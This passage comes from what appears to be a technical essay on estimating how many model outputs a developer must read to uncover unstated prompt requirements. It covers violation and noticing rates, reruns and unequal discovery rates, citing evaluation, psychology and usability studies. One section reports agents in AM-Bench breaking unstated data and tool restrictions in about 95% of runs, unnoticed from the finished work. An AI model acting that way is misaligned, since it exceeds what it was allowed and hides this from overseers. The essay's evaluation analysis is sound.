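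*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) still uses this scoring convention. It tests models on professionals' questions about spreadsheets, using 791 criteria, of which 124 are conditional. The condition usually concerns what the response includes rather than what the user asked. If the condition is not triggered, the judge marks the criterion as met, so an empty response would meet all 124. To avoid rewarding empty responses, the paper passes an attempt only if it meets every criterion for the task, and an empty response must fail at least one. Averaging the individual criteria instead would inflate the scores.

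A developer can estimate *v* separately by running the prompt on the relevant requests from the sample used to estimate *r* and counting the replies that violate the requirement. If 12 of the 40 replies about foreign trips omit the entry rules, *v* is about 30%, with a margin of error of roughly 14 points.

Sampling more requests gives a better estimate than repeatedly running the same few. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, removed information from short programming exercises and had models attempt each one ten times. On 50% to 73% of the exercises, depending on the model and the version of the test, the researchers could not distinguish the ten programs by their behaviour. If the same holds for itineraries, the model may always mention visas for China and never for Brazil. Ten runs of the China request would then give an estimated violation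 rate of zero.

### Measurements on newer models

Several studies from 2026 suggest that newer models still break unstated requirements, at rates that depend heavily on the type of requirement. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates. It gave agents 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, with restrictions on which data and tools they could use. The agents ran on two versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3.

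The agents obeyed the restrictions in 98.7% of runs when the instructions stated them, in 46.6% when the wording was ambiguous, and in only 4.7% when the instructions omitted them, a violation rate of about 95%. They completed the task about as often without the restrictions in their instructions (77.5% of runs) as with them (77.0%), so a developer who looked only at the finished work could easily have missed the violations.

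Huang and colleagues supplied tools to tempt an agent to break the restrictions, and a model has little chance of guessing that a particular file is off limits. Their result therefore applies poorly to visa rules, which a model can infer from general knowledge, and better to rules specific to one organisation, such as a travel company's policy of recommending only insured guides.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tests whether models follow unstated constraints that they should be able to infer. Each of its 100 scenarios has two versions, one with a constraint that should change the answer and one without it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 followed the constraint in all 100, while GPT-5.4 violated it in eight and Llama 4 Scout in 20.

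These counts use each model's most common answer to a scenario, so a model that ignored the constraint on three attempts out of ten would still count as respecting it. A model with zero failures on this test may therefore still violate the constraint occasionally, and a developer looking for such violations would want the individual answers. Claude Opus 4.6 also acted as if the constraint applied in 19 scenarios where it did not, and GPT-5.4 did so in 29.

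*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) reports much more frequent failures among 16 models tested on 205 requests to a simulated phone assistant. For example, if two people share a pair of earphones, the assistant should switch to mono sound so that each hears the whole podcast. The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios. However, the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so these failure rates are a poor guide to how often models fail on ordinary requests.

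Their comparison of versions is more useful because it shows that a developer can't assume *v* falls with every new model. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. Yang and colleagues also found that some updates made models worse at meeting unstated requirements.

Using a different model's *v* is also unsafe. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) compares agents that receive a rule from the user with agents that find the same rule in a document. In its baseline runs, six of the twelve models broke the rule 45 to 64 percentage points more often when it was in a document. Gemma 4 31B's violation rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 66.0%. For the other six models, the increase was 0.5 to 5.2 points. These tests don't directly measure missing requirements, because the rule was at least written down somewhere, but they show how much two current models can differ under identical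 conditions.

Studies of program code cover security, a requirement that users often leave unstated. *BaxBench* tests models by having them write the server side of web applications and then trying to attack the results. In one set of runs reported in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), 17 of 26 working programs withstood the attacks when the prompt did not mention security, a violation rate of 35%. When the prompt included a reminder written to match the attacks, 23 of 27 withstood them, a rate of 15%.

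A developer who hasn't seen the attacks can't write such a precise reminder. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), a general sentence asking for secure code raised the share of working and secure solutions by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of four current models, but most of the 450 tasks still lacked a working and secure solution. A broad instruction can therefore leave many of the specific requirements it covers unmet.

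In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 4,487 solutions to programming tasks that had already passed the official tests, and found that 34.4% broke some requirement that the task stated or implied. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. When a task did not state a requirement, Yao and colleagues faulted a solution for breaking it only if at least half of the models met it without being told. Otherwise they blamed the instructions. The 34.4% therefore excludes violations of unstated requirements that most models miss. It is also the share of solutions that broke any of a task's requirements, not the violation rate for a particular one.

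These figures can't be copied directly into the formula for a trip adviser, but they suggest a rough way to choose *v*. If a competent stranger could not infer the requirement, it is reasonable to assume *v* is close to 1, so *q* is about *r* × *d*. If a stranger could infer it, *v* may be anywhere from nearly zero to a third or more, and the developer should measure similar requirements on the model they use. Because the researchers mostly designed their tests so that the requirement always applied, the developer must still estimate *r* from their own requests.

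### Why a better model can leave more faults undiscovered

Halving the violation rate *v* halves the harm but doubles the number of outputs a developer must read to find a violation. If the developer reads a fixed number of outputs before launch, a model with a lower *v* can therefore be worse for users, because its violations are more likely to be missed and left unfixed.

Suppose a model breaks a global requirement in 40% of outputs. The developer reads four outputs, notices every violation, and fixes the prompt completely after seeing one. The chance that none of the four contains a violation is 0.6^4, or 13%, so averaged over many such requirements, 0.4 × 0.13 = 5.2% of replies after launch will break the requirement. If a better model breaks it in only 20% of outputs, the chance of seeing no violation rises to 41%, and an average of 8.2% of replies will break it. The first model does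 better after launch because the developer is more likely to see a violation and fix the prompt.

Further improvement does reduce the average harm, which falls to 4.1% at a violation rate of 5%. For someone who reads *N* outputs and notices every violation, the average harm is greatest when *r* × *v* equals 1/(*N* + 1), because *q*(1 − *q*)^*N* peaks at that value of *q*. This is 20% for four outputs and about 2% for 50.

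After launch, a team might read a random 1% of live replies and notice half of the violations in them. Each violation then has a 1 in 200 chance of revealing the requirement, so the team finds it after 200 violations on average, whatever the violation rate. With 10,000 requests a day, a fifth of them for foreign trips, a model that omits the entry rules half the time produces 200 violations in about five hours. A model that omits them once in a thousand foreign trips takes 100 days.

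## How often a reader notices a violation

The calculations so far have assumed that a reader notices all violations, 80% of them, or half. This noticing rate, *d*, is harder to estimate than the other two rates in the calculations. A developer can count the foreign trips in a request log, but has no record of the violations a reader overlooked.

### Why readers miss violations

An omission, such as a missing visa reminder, is hard to notice because there is no wrong sentence to catch the reader's attention. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from spoken consultations, suggests that doctors also find omissions hard to notice.

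Other violations are visible but take knowledge or work to recognise, such as the scattered sights, which few readers could spot without a map. Yang and colleagues give a similar example from their code-explanation task, where the reader has to judge whether the explanation correctly describes how the program runs. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent wording and citations strongly influenced people's assessments of model answers and could mask factual errors.

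When checking takes work, reading more slowly can save time. The total reading time is roughly 3*t*/(*r* × *v* × *d*), where *t* is the time spent on each output, so the developer wants *t*/*d* as small as possible. Suppose 10% of itineraries have badly scattered sights. A developer who reads each itinerary for three minutes and notices 20% of the bad ones needs 149 outputs, or about seven and a half hours. A developer who traces every route on a map might spend eight minutes per itinerary but notice 90% of them, and would need only 32 outputs, or a little over four hours.

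Finally, a reader may have the necessary knowledge but not be thinking of the requirement. Radiologists have this problem with incidental findings, which are important things on a scan that they weren't looking for. *How did I miss that?* simulated the problem in a laboratory by having people search for specific items and broad categories at the same time. When the category items were rarer than the specific items, people missed 37.5% of the category items but only 5% of the specific ones. These people at least knew which categories to look for, whereas a developer who has never thought about visas doesn't know to look for visa requirements.

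### What people catch in AI-written text

Medicine provides some of the best figures, because doctors review AI-drafted notes before approving them. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes using a model's drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

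The audit also found six omissions. When the physicians wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases. According to the paper, this suggests that the items mattered little. It may also explain why reviewers miss omissions, since a physician who wouldn't think to write something down is unlikely to notice that a draft lacks it.

*For the record* cites a larger effect of human review, which cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But doctors know what a note should contain, so their task is easier than looking for a requirement nobody has stated.

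Readers also differ greatly in how much they edit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 143 of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited. The average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of that variation is surely taste, so it doesn't measure *d*, but physicians who edit so differently probably don't catch the same errors.

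Surveys are less informative. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, questioned 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom said they checked AI output, for example against other online sources. Somebody who checks the opening hours in an itinerary may still not think of visas. (Nor can a developer assume that a model will catch what people miss: two models found only 12.1% of 145 known errors in manuscripts in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026).)

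None of these studies measured how often developers notice violations of a requirement they have not thought of. A *d* of about 0.8 seems reasonable for a visible error in a subject the reader knows well, but even 0.5 may be optimistic for an omission that nobody has mentioned.

### Requirements that form during reading

A reader's idea of a good output changes as they read, so *d* can differ between the fifth output and the fiftieth. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this "criteria drift". They watched nine practitioners use a tool that turns a person's grades into automatic checks. The outputs came from a model that extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described them.

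Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. One of them, who had graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, reported finding "some rules that aren't included in the prompt". The formula describes this kind of discovery. Three participants had trouble keeping all their criteria in mind, which suggests that *d* for any one requirement falls as a reader's list grows.

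Drift can also make readers more lenient. The same five people reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. Two participants initially rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Similarly, a developer who reads 30 itineraries without a visa reminder may come to see the omission as normal.

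Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) studied the change more systematically in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services. Each participant wrote criteria for three prompts, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three outputs. Five language models did the same.

People often added criteria because an output was wrong or lacked something. When one output recommended diets that could be harmful, a dietitian added a rule excluding them. The models did not add criteria in response to gaps like this. All three groups also wrote criteria around features the outputs already had, such as bulleted lists. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an output was understandable before they saw any outputs, and an average of 4.2 afterwards.

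If readers get their ideas of what a reply should include from the outputs themselves, they may most easily notice an omission when the model makes it only some of the time. After reading an itinerary that explains the entry rules, a reader may wonder why the next one doesn't. If the model never mentions visas, *v* is 1, but nothing in the outputs suggests that it should mention them. A developer can partly avoid this problem by taking ten minutes to list what a good reply needs before reading any.

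Experience with outputs doesn't always change people's criteria. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), teaching experts set criteria for a chatbot before using it, and the team made no major structural changes to the criteria afterwards. Perhaps careful preparation left them with less to discover.

If *d* changes during reading, the developer can multiply together the chances of finding nothing in each output. Suppose 10% of outputs violate the visa rule, and the reader notices a fifth of the violations in the first 20 outputs and half of them after that. The chance of finding nothing is then 0.98^20 × 0.95^(*N* − 20), and a 95% chance of discovery requires 71 outputs, compared with 59 if the reader noticed half of the violations from the start.

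### Rare violations are easier to miss

People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2005, using an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports their main result, that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

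Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the effect among professionals. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a much larger difference among players of a baggage-screening game. They spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The two groups contained different items, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

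Searchers may miss rare targets because they get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly, or because they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. It seems plausible that the same could happen to someone reading their eightieth itinerary.

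If the effect applies to model outputs, *d* falls as *r* × *v* falls, so the 3/*q* shortcut gives too few outputs for rare violations when *d* was measured on common ones. With the 2005 figures, a developer who measured *d* on common violations would use 0.93 and calculate that finding a violation in 1% of outputs takes 321 outputs. The correct *d* would be 0.70, which gives 427, or a third more. This correction is modest compared with the uncertainty in *v*, but if *d* dropped as far as it did in the game, the developer would need more than three times as many outputs.

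The effect may not carry over unchanged to reading model outputs, because most of the evidence comes from people searching images for a target they already know. The effect also depends on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had people judge whether coloured dots were blue, and reduced the share of blue dots from half to a tenth. People who got feedback after each answer called fewer ambiguous dots blue, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, while people who got none called more of them blue. A developer reading outputs alone gets no feedback, so they might count more borderline cases as violations as clear violations become rarer.

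The closest evidence on text supports the usual effect. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 simulated work emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Assuming a lower *d* for rare violations is therefore prudent, but without relying on any particular number.

### Lapses and blind spots

The average noticing rate alone doesn't determine how much reading is needed. Suppose again that 10% of outputs violate the visa rule and that *d* is 0.5. If the reader has an independent 50% chance of noticing each violation, perhaps because their attention comes and goes, then *q* is 0.05, and reading 59 outputs gives them a 95% chance of noticing at least one violation.

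But *d* would also average 0.5 if half of all developers always noticed a missing visa reminder and the other half never did. A developer picked at random then discovers the requirement with probability

*P* = 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^*N*)

This probability is 48% after 29 outputs and 49.9% after 59, and it never exceeds 50%. A developer with the blind spot could read ten thousand itineraries and learn nothing about visas. They also couldn't tell from their own reading that they had the blind spot.

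Adding readers raises the maximum chance of finding the fault. With *k* readers picked at random, the chance that at least one can see the fault is 1 − 0.5^*k*, or 75% for two readers. If each reads *n* different outputs, the chance that none of them finds it is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^*n*)^*k*.

| Readers | Highest possible chance of discovery | Outputs each for a 95% chance | Total outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
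| 1 | 50% | impossible | – |
| 2 | 75% | impossible | – |
| 4 | 94% | impossible | – |
| 5 | 97% | 22 | 110 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 7 | 70 |
| 59 | over 99.9% | 1 | 59 |

If a different person reads each output, the total is 59 again, because each output is then an independent trial. A team that can do 100 readings does better with ten people reading ten outputs each than with one person reading all 100.

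Visual search experiments can test whether misses are random or repeatable. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls, and showed each display twice at different points in the session. A person misses a share *P*1 of the targets the first time, *P*2 the second time, and *P*12 both times. *P*12 should equal *P*1 × *P*2 if misses are random, and the smaller of *P*1 and *P*2 if they are fully repeatable.

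When the letters were clear, the misses were almost entirely random. On a noisy background resembling a mammogram, they were a mixture, and people tended to miss the faintest letters repeatedly. Li and colleagues calculate the share of targets that a person would miss every time as

(*P*12 − *P*1 × *P*2) / (1 − *P*1 − *P*2 + *P*12)

For example, someone who misses half of the targets on each occasion and 40% on both would always miss 37.5% of them.

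Drawing yellow boxes around every letter reduced the repeatable misses. Eye tracking in a second paper, *Errors in visual search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, 2025), suggests that the boxes worked mainly by making people look at places they would otherwise have skipped. Highlighting every place name in an itinerary might similarly help a reader spot scattered sights, but a missing sentence can't be highlighted.

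These experiments concern particular displays, and repeatedly missing the violation in one itinerary is less serious than missing every violation of a requirement. A developer may always overlook a missing visa reminder in an itinerary for Brazil but notice one in an itinerary for China. Reading more outputs will help this developer, though rereading the Brazilian itinerary won't.

People also seem to overlook some requirements entirely. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about diet safety before seeing outputs and 2.0 afterwards, while lay people wrote none at either stage. A lay reader without such a criterion would probably pass a harmful diet however many outputs they read.

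Disagreement between evaluators often has the same source. van der Maden and colleagues list differing interpretations of the same quality as a known weakness of human evaluation. Two participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues both had a rule against hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore any name that appeared as a hashtag, such as #Nike, and would see "Nike" in the output as a violation. The other wanted the model to drop the symbol and extract "Nike".

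Yang and colleagues had three annotators per task each choose up to ten important requirements, and their choices diverged. The researchers deliberately kept these differences because people have different priorities. A low agreement score between two readers may therefore be a reason to keep both readers, although someone still has to decide which complaints are real requirements.

A second reader helps most if they tend to miss different violations from the first. For the trip adviser, a colleague who holds a different passport is probably more useful than another developer from the same team. The two should also read separately. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which searching in pairs did not improve detection of rare targets.

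### Measuring the noticing rate with planted violations

A developer can estimate *d* by planting violations and counting how many a reader catches. For the visa rule, the developer takes good itineraries for foreign trips, deletes the entry rules, and mixes the altered itineraries with ordinary outputs. A colleague who doesn't know what the developer changed reads the whole set and marks any problems.

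A model can do the editing. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes a prompt for planting errors in model responses. The model returns the altered text, a log of the changes, and a rating of how hard the error would be for a general reader to spot. The study's four kinds of error include swapped names and crucial omissions. The log makes scoring easy, but the difficulty rating is only the model's guess, so the test still needs real readers.

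The colleague must not know the requirement in advance. After catching one missing visa reminder, they will look for others, so only their catches up to that point measure how well they notice it unprompted. Planting violations of many different requirements is therefore better than planting the same one repeatedly. If four colleagues each face ten requirements and together catch 20 of the 40 violations, *d* is about 50%, with a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points. For a violation in 10% of outputs, that range means reading between 45 and 87 outputs.

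To tell whether misses are lapses or blind spots, the developer can check whether readers who missed one violation catch a second violation of the same requirement. With *d* at 0.5, about half of these readers will catch the second if misses are lapses, and none will if misses are blind spots.

Planted violations should be rare, because the mammography results suggest that readers catch a larger share of faults when faults are common, which would inflate the estimate of *d*. In the session where half the cases had cancer, *d* was 0.88, compared with 0.70 in normal work. But at one planted violation per ten outputs, the test with four colleagues takes 400 readings, or about 20 hours at three minutes each. That much reading is hard to justify for a single prompt, though a team can reuse the estimate for similar products, and the unaltered outputs may reveal real faults.

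Even a careful test probably overestimates *d* for the requirements that matter most here, because developers can plant violations only of requirements they have thought of, and their colleagues have likely thought of many of the same ones.

Planting known cases doesn't necessarily make readers more thorough. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting them in breast screening did not improve detection over having two people read each case. A team that wants to find more faults, rather than measure how many it misses, may do better to use the time for a second reader.

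## When outputs are not independent draws and requirements differ in frequency

Even several attentive readers can miss a requirement if the outputs they read all come from the same few requests. The basic formula assumes that each output is the model's reply to a new request picked at random from real use, and that there is a single discovery rate *q*. Developers seldom meet these conditions. They rerun a handful of saved test requests after every change, they invent the requests themselves, and they look for requirements that differ widely in how easily they show up. In each of these situations, the formula usually underestimates how many outputs must be read.

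### Running the same requests again

The request determines whether a requirement applies, so running the model again on the same request can't change that. If none of the saved requests is for a foreign trip, even a hundred reruns can't produce a reply that breaks the visa rule.

If a requirement applies to a fraction *r* of real requests, the chance that it applies to none of *m* randomly chosen requests is (1 − *r*)^*m*. For ten requests, this chance is 11% when *r* is 20% and 60% when *r* is 5%.

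Suppose the developer runs each of the *m* requests *k* times and reads every reply. If the requirement applies to a request, each reply reveals it with probability *v* × *d*. The chance that at least one of the *k* replies reveals it is then 1 − (1 − *v* × *d*)^*k*. The requirement applies to a random request with probability *r*, so the chance that one request and its *k* replies reveal it is *r* × (1 − (1 − *v* × *d*)^*k*). The developer misses the requirement only if all *m* requests fail to reveal it, which gives:

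*P* = 1 − [1 − *r* × (1 − (1 − *v* × *d*)^*k*)]^*m*

When *k* is 1, this is the basic formula. The table shows what happens when a developer reads 100 outputs in total, with *r* = 0.05, *v* = 0.5 and *d* = 1.

| Different requests | Runs of each | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 92% |
| 50 | 2 | 85% |
| 20 | 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 10 | 40% |
| 5 | 20 | 23% |
| 1 | 100 | 5% |

For a fixed amount of reading, running each request once is always best, because a second run of the same request adds less to the chance of discovery than the first. However many times the developer runs the requests, that chance can't exceed 1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*. A 95% chance therefore requires at least 14 different requests if *r* is 0.2, 59 if *r* is 0.05 and 149 if *r* is 0.02.

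A saved test set can make a developer feel much more thorough than they are. Someone who reruns 30 saved requests after each of 20 prompt changes and reads every reply has read 600 outputs. But if a requirement applies to 2% of real requests, the chance that it applies to any of those 30 is only 45%. Reading replies to 600 different requests would almost certainly reveal the requirement, assuming that every version of the prompt leads the model to violate it half the time it applies and that the reader notices every violation.

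Global requirements are an exception. If *r* is 1, the formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − *v* × *d*)^(*m* × *k*), so only the total number of outputs matters. In principle, a developer looking for dangerous suggestions could read 373 replies to a few requests instead of one reply to each of 373 requests. But a model is surely more likely to suggest something dangerous for a week in the mountains than for a weekend of museums, so varying the requests is still safer.

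### How much a rerun adds

The calculation above assumes that the model is equally likely to break the visa rule on every foreign trip. But as Richter and Papadakis's programming experiment suggested, a model may behave much the same way each time it receives the same request. In the extreme case, it always omits the entry rules for half of the foreign destinations and never for the others. If the reader notices every violation, reruns then add nothing, and the chance of discovery is 1 − (1 − *r* × *v*)^*m*. Ten requests run ten times each would reveal the requirement 22% of the time instead of 40%. A developer who ran 100 different requests once each would still have a 92% chance, because only the average violation rate matters when no request is repeated.

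*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes a similar distinction for a model's average score. Some of the uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test, and some from the model answering the same question differently each time. Repeated answers reduce only the second kind. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Collecting six answers per question instead of one removes five-ninths of the variance, and no number of answers can remove more than two-thirds.

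Near-copies of the same request cause the same problem. Miller calculated the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, for a reading test called DROP, which asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for the similarity between questions about the same passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many unrelated questions. A developer whose 100 requests consist of 20 groups of five near-copies (Paris in May, Paris in June) effectively has 20 requests run five times each, which gives a 63% chance of discovery at the rates in the table.

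Researchers disagree about how alike a model's repeated answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that replies to the same open-ended request shared phrases and ideas, both within one model and across different models. In a pool of replies from 25 models, the 50 most similar replies to a request came from about eight models on average. Reading replies from a second model may therefore add less variety than a developer would expect.

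*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this interpretation. Among pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded the earlier paper's similarity threshold. Much of the measured similarity may come from both replies answering the same question. The reanalysis doesn't settle whether models are that uniform. Neither paper measured violations, which can differ even between similar replies, since two itineraries for Brazil could share nearly every sentence while only one mentions entry rules.

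A developer can check this with a requirement they already know. They might pick ten requests for foreign trips, run each five times, and count the requests whose five replies all mention the entry rules or all omit them. If the model omits the rules half the time and each run is independent, this should happen for only about one request in 16. If it happens for most of the ten, reruns add very little information.

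Reruns are more useful for comparing two prompts or models. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) analysed millions of answers, comparing pairs of models on the same questions. Variation between answers to the same question usually caused more uncertainty than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers made real differences much easier to detect. A developer testing whether a new instruction makes the model omit entry rules less often can therefore benefit from running the same foreign trips several times. Wang also notes that repeated runs on a fixed set of questions can't show how the result would change with different questions.

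### The same calculation in animal health

Vets testing for a disease have a similar problem, because infected animals are often concentrated in a few herds. *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) gives the same sample-size formula as Yang and colleagues, with the share of infected animals in place of *r* × *v* and the sensitivity of the test in place of *d*. For herds, Sergeant first calculates the chance of detecting the disease in one infected herd, then uses that chance as the sensitivity when calculating how many herds to visit. If herds are requests and animals are replies, this is the formula for *m* requests run *k* times.

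*Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* (Casey-Bryars, Tratalos and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to plan testing for a virus that midges spread among cattle. The paper assumed that early in an outbreak 5% of herds would be infected, 30% of the animals in each infected herd would carry the virus, and the test would detect 99% of infected animals. For a 95% chance of detection, the formula gives 62 herds with nine animals tested in each, or 558 animals in total.

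Testing one animal per herd would take only 201 animals, but the vets would have to visit 201 farms. Casey-Bryars and colleagues chose to minimise farm visits because of the logistics and cost. A developer can take another request from a log with almost no effort but needs minutes to read each reply, so running 201 requests once each is much better than running 62 requests nine times each.

Casey-Bryars and colleagues also describe a French surveillance programme that ignored herds. It set its target using the overall share of infected animals, and may have missed a strain of the virus that was present between 2013 and 2015. The programme later took herds into account. Two-stage calculations are now routine in the field. For example, *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan* uses one to decide how many villages to visit in India, and how many animals to test in each, for 14 diseases.

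Sergeant also covers a departure from independence that makes discovery easier. When a sample is a large share of a small population, and nobody tests the same animal twice, each negative result makes the remaining animals slightly more likely to be infected. Suppose a developer has replies to 200 different requests and five of them break the visa rule. A random sample of 100 replies has a 97% chance of including at least one violation, compared with 92% from the basic formula. This advantage doesn't help with requirements that apply to none of the 200 requests.

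### Requests that do not resemble real use

Discovery depends on the relevance rate among the requests the developer runs, which may be quite different from the rate among customers. Suppose a fifth of customers want to go abroad but only 5% of the developer's invented requests are for foreign trips. If the model omits the entry rules half the time and the reader always notices, *q* is 0.025 for the developer's requests, compared with 0.1 for customers' requests. Reading 29 outputs then gives the developer a 52% chance of discovery instead of 95%, and reaching 95% requires 119 outputs.

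The requests a developer invents are probably least representative for the requirements the developer most needs to find. A developer who has never needed a visa may not think to put visa rules in the prompt, and for the same reason may not think to test a trip that requires one. Reading more outputs from the invented requests can't fix this.

Yang and colleagues doubt, in the appendix that contains their formula, whether developers have a diverse dataset. A large number of outputs is not evidence of diversity. If a developer reads replies to 90 invented domestic requests and ten real ones, only the replies to the real ones can reveal the visa rule. At a discovery rate of 0.1 each, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten will reveal it.

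Real requests can also be unrepresentative. A week of requests from January may include hardly any summer trips, and the weather rule may apply much more often in typhoon season. A random sample from a full year of requests avoids this problem, but a new product won't have a year of requests to sample.

Nielsen (2000) gives a similar warning about website testing in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*. His calculation holds only for comparable users who will use the site in similar ways. If a site serves both children and parents, he recommends testing three or four people from each group. For the trip adviser, school-party organisers and business travellers might differ enough to count as separate groups. A developer who samples only the larger group will miss requirements that apply only to the smaller one.

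An unrepresentative set can also speed up discovery. If half of the test requests are for foreign trips, *q* for the visa rule rises to 0.25 and 11 outputs are enough. But a developer who doesn't know about the visa rule can only get such a set by luck or by deliberately including unusual requests.

### Requirements with unequal discovery rates

Even when requests are varied, fresh and representative, a developer who puts an average discovery rate into the formula will overestimate the share of requirements found. Suppose a prompt omits 20 requirements. Ten have a discovery rate of 0.19 and ten have a rate of 0.01, so the average is 0.1. With that average, the basic formula gives 95% of requirements found after 29 outputs. On average, those outputs would reveal 99.8% of the common requirements and 25% of the rare ones, or 63% overall.

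| Outputs read | Found if every *q* is 0.1 | Found when *q* is 0.19 | Found when *q* is 0.01 | Overall, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 57% | 4% | 30% |
| 10 | 65% | 88% | 10% | 49% |
| 29 | 95% | 99.8% | 25% | 63% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 82% |
| 230 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% | 95% |

To find 95% of the requirements on average, the developer has to read 230 outputs, not the 29 calculated from the average rate. The average rate is misleading because once the developer has found the common requirements, their high rates produce only repeats, while the rare ones are as hard to find as before. Since (1 − *q*)^*N* is a convex function of *q*, the average chance of missing a requirement is higher than the chance calculated from the average rate.

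The error is easy to overlook because it is small for the first few outputs and grows later. A developer who reads four outputs will find about 30% of the requirements, close to the 34% that the average rate implies. After 29 outputs they will have found 12 or 13 of the 20, and they will find only about two more in the next 29. They could reasonably conclude from this slowdown that the list is almost complete, although more than a third of the requirements were still missing after the first 29 outputs.

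Finding every requirement is harder still. A 95% chance of finding all 20 takes 57 outputs when every discovery rate is 0.1, but 525 when ten requirements have a rate of 0.19 and ten have a rate of 0.01, almost entirely because of the rare ones.

Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that discovery rates for real prompts are very unequal. In their tests on health advice and lesson planning, outputs failed unstated requirements 40.5% of the time on average. At that rate, by the basic formula, six outputs are enough for a 95% chance of finding a violation if the reader notices every one. But in 25.1% of cases the model failed on at most 2% of inputs, and six outputs have at most an 11% chance of revealing a failure that rare. Even if six outputs were certain to reveal every other requirement, they would reveal no more than 78% of all the requirements on average.

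This is another reason to plan for the smallest fault worth catching. If a developer has rough estimates of *q* for several known requirements, they can calculate 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N* for each and average the results. Averaging the rates first overestimates the average chance of seeing a violation.

Requirements can also apply together. The same foreign trip may need both visa and vaccination information, and a model that omits one may omit the other. This makes the number of requirements a developer finds more variable without changing its average. Suppose each of two requirements has a discovery rate of 0.1 and the developer reads ten outputs. If their violations are independent, the developer finds neither 12% of the time. If the violations always appear together and the developer notices both or neither, the developer finds neither 35% of the time and both the other 65%.

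### How usability testing encountered these problems

Usability researchers watch people use a product and list the problems they run into. Many have estimated the share of problems that *N* people will reveal as 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, with people in place of outputs. In *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption*, Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2013) list a well-known 1992 study by Robert Virzi of GTE Laboratories among those that supported using three to five people.

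Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted the formula to 11 studies, five in which users tried out a product and six in which evaluators inspected one using established usability principles. They describe discovery in a user test as having two steps. The user has to experience the problem, and the experimenter has to realise that this has happened. For prompts, the first step corresponds to *r* × *v* and the second to *d*.

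Each user found 31% of the problems on average, and at that rate five users find about 84%. Nielsen's 2000 article popularised this as a rule that five users find 85%. He acknowledged that finding every problem would take at least 15 users, but recommended spending the money on three tests of five users, with a redesign after each.

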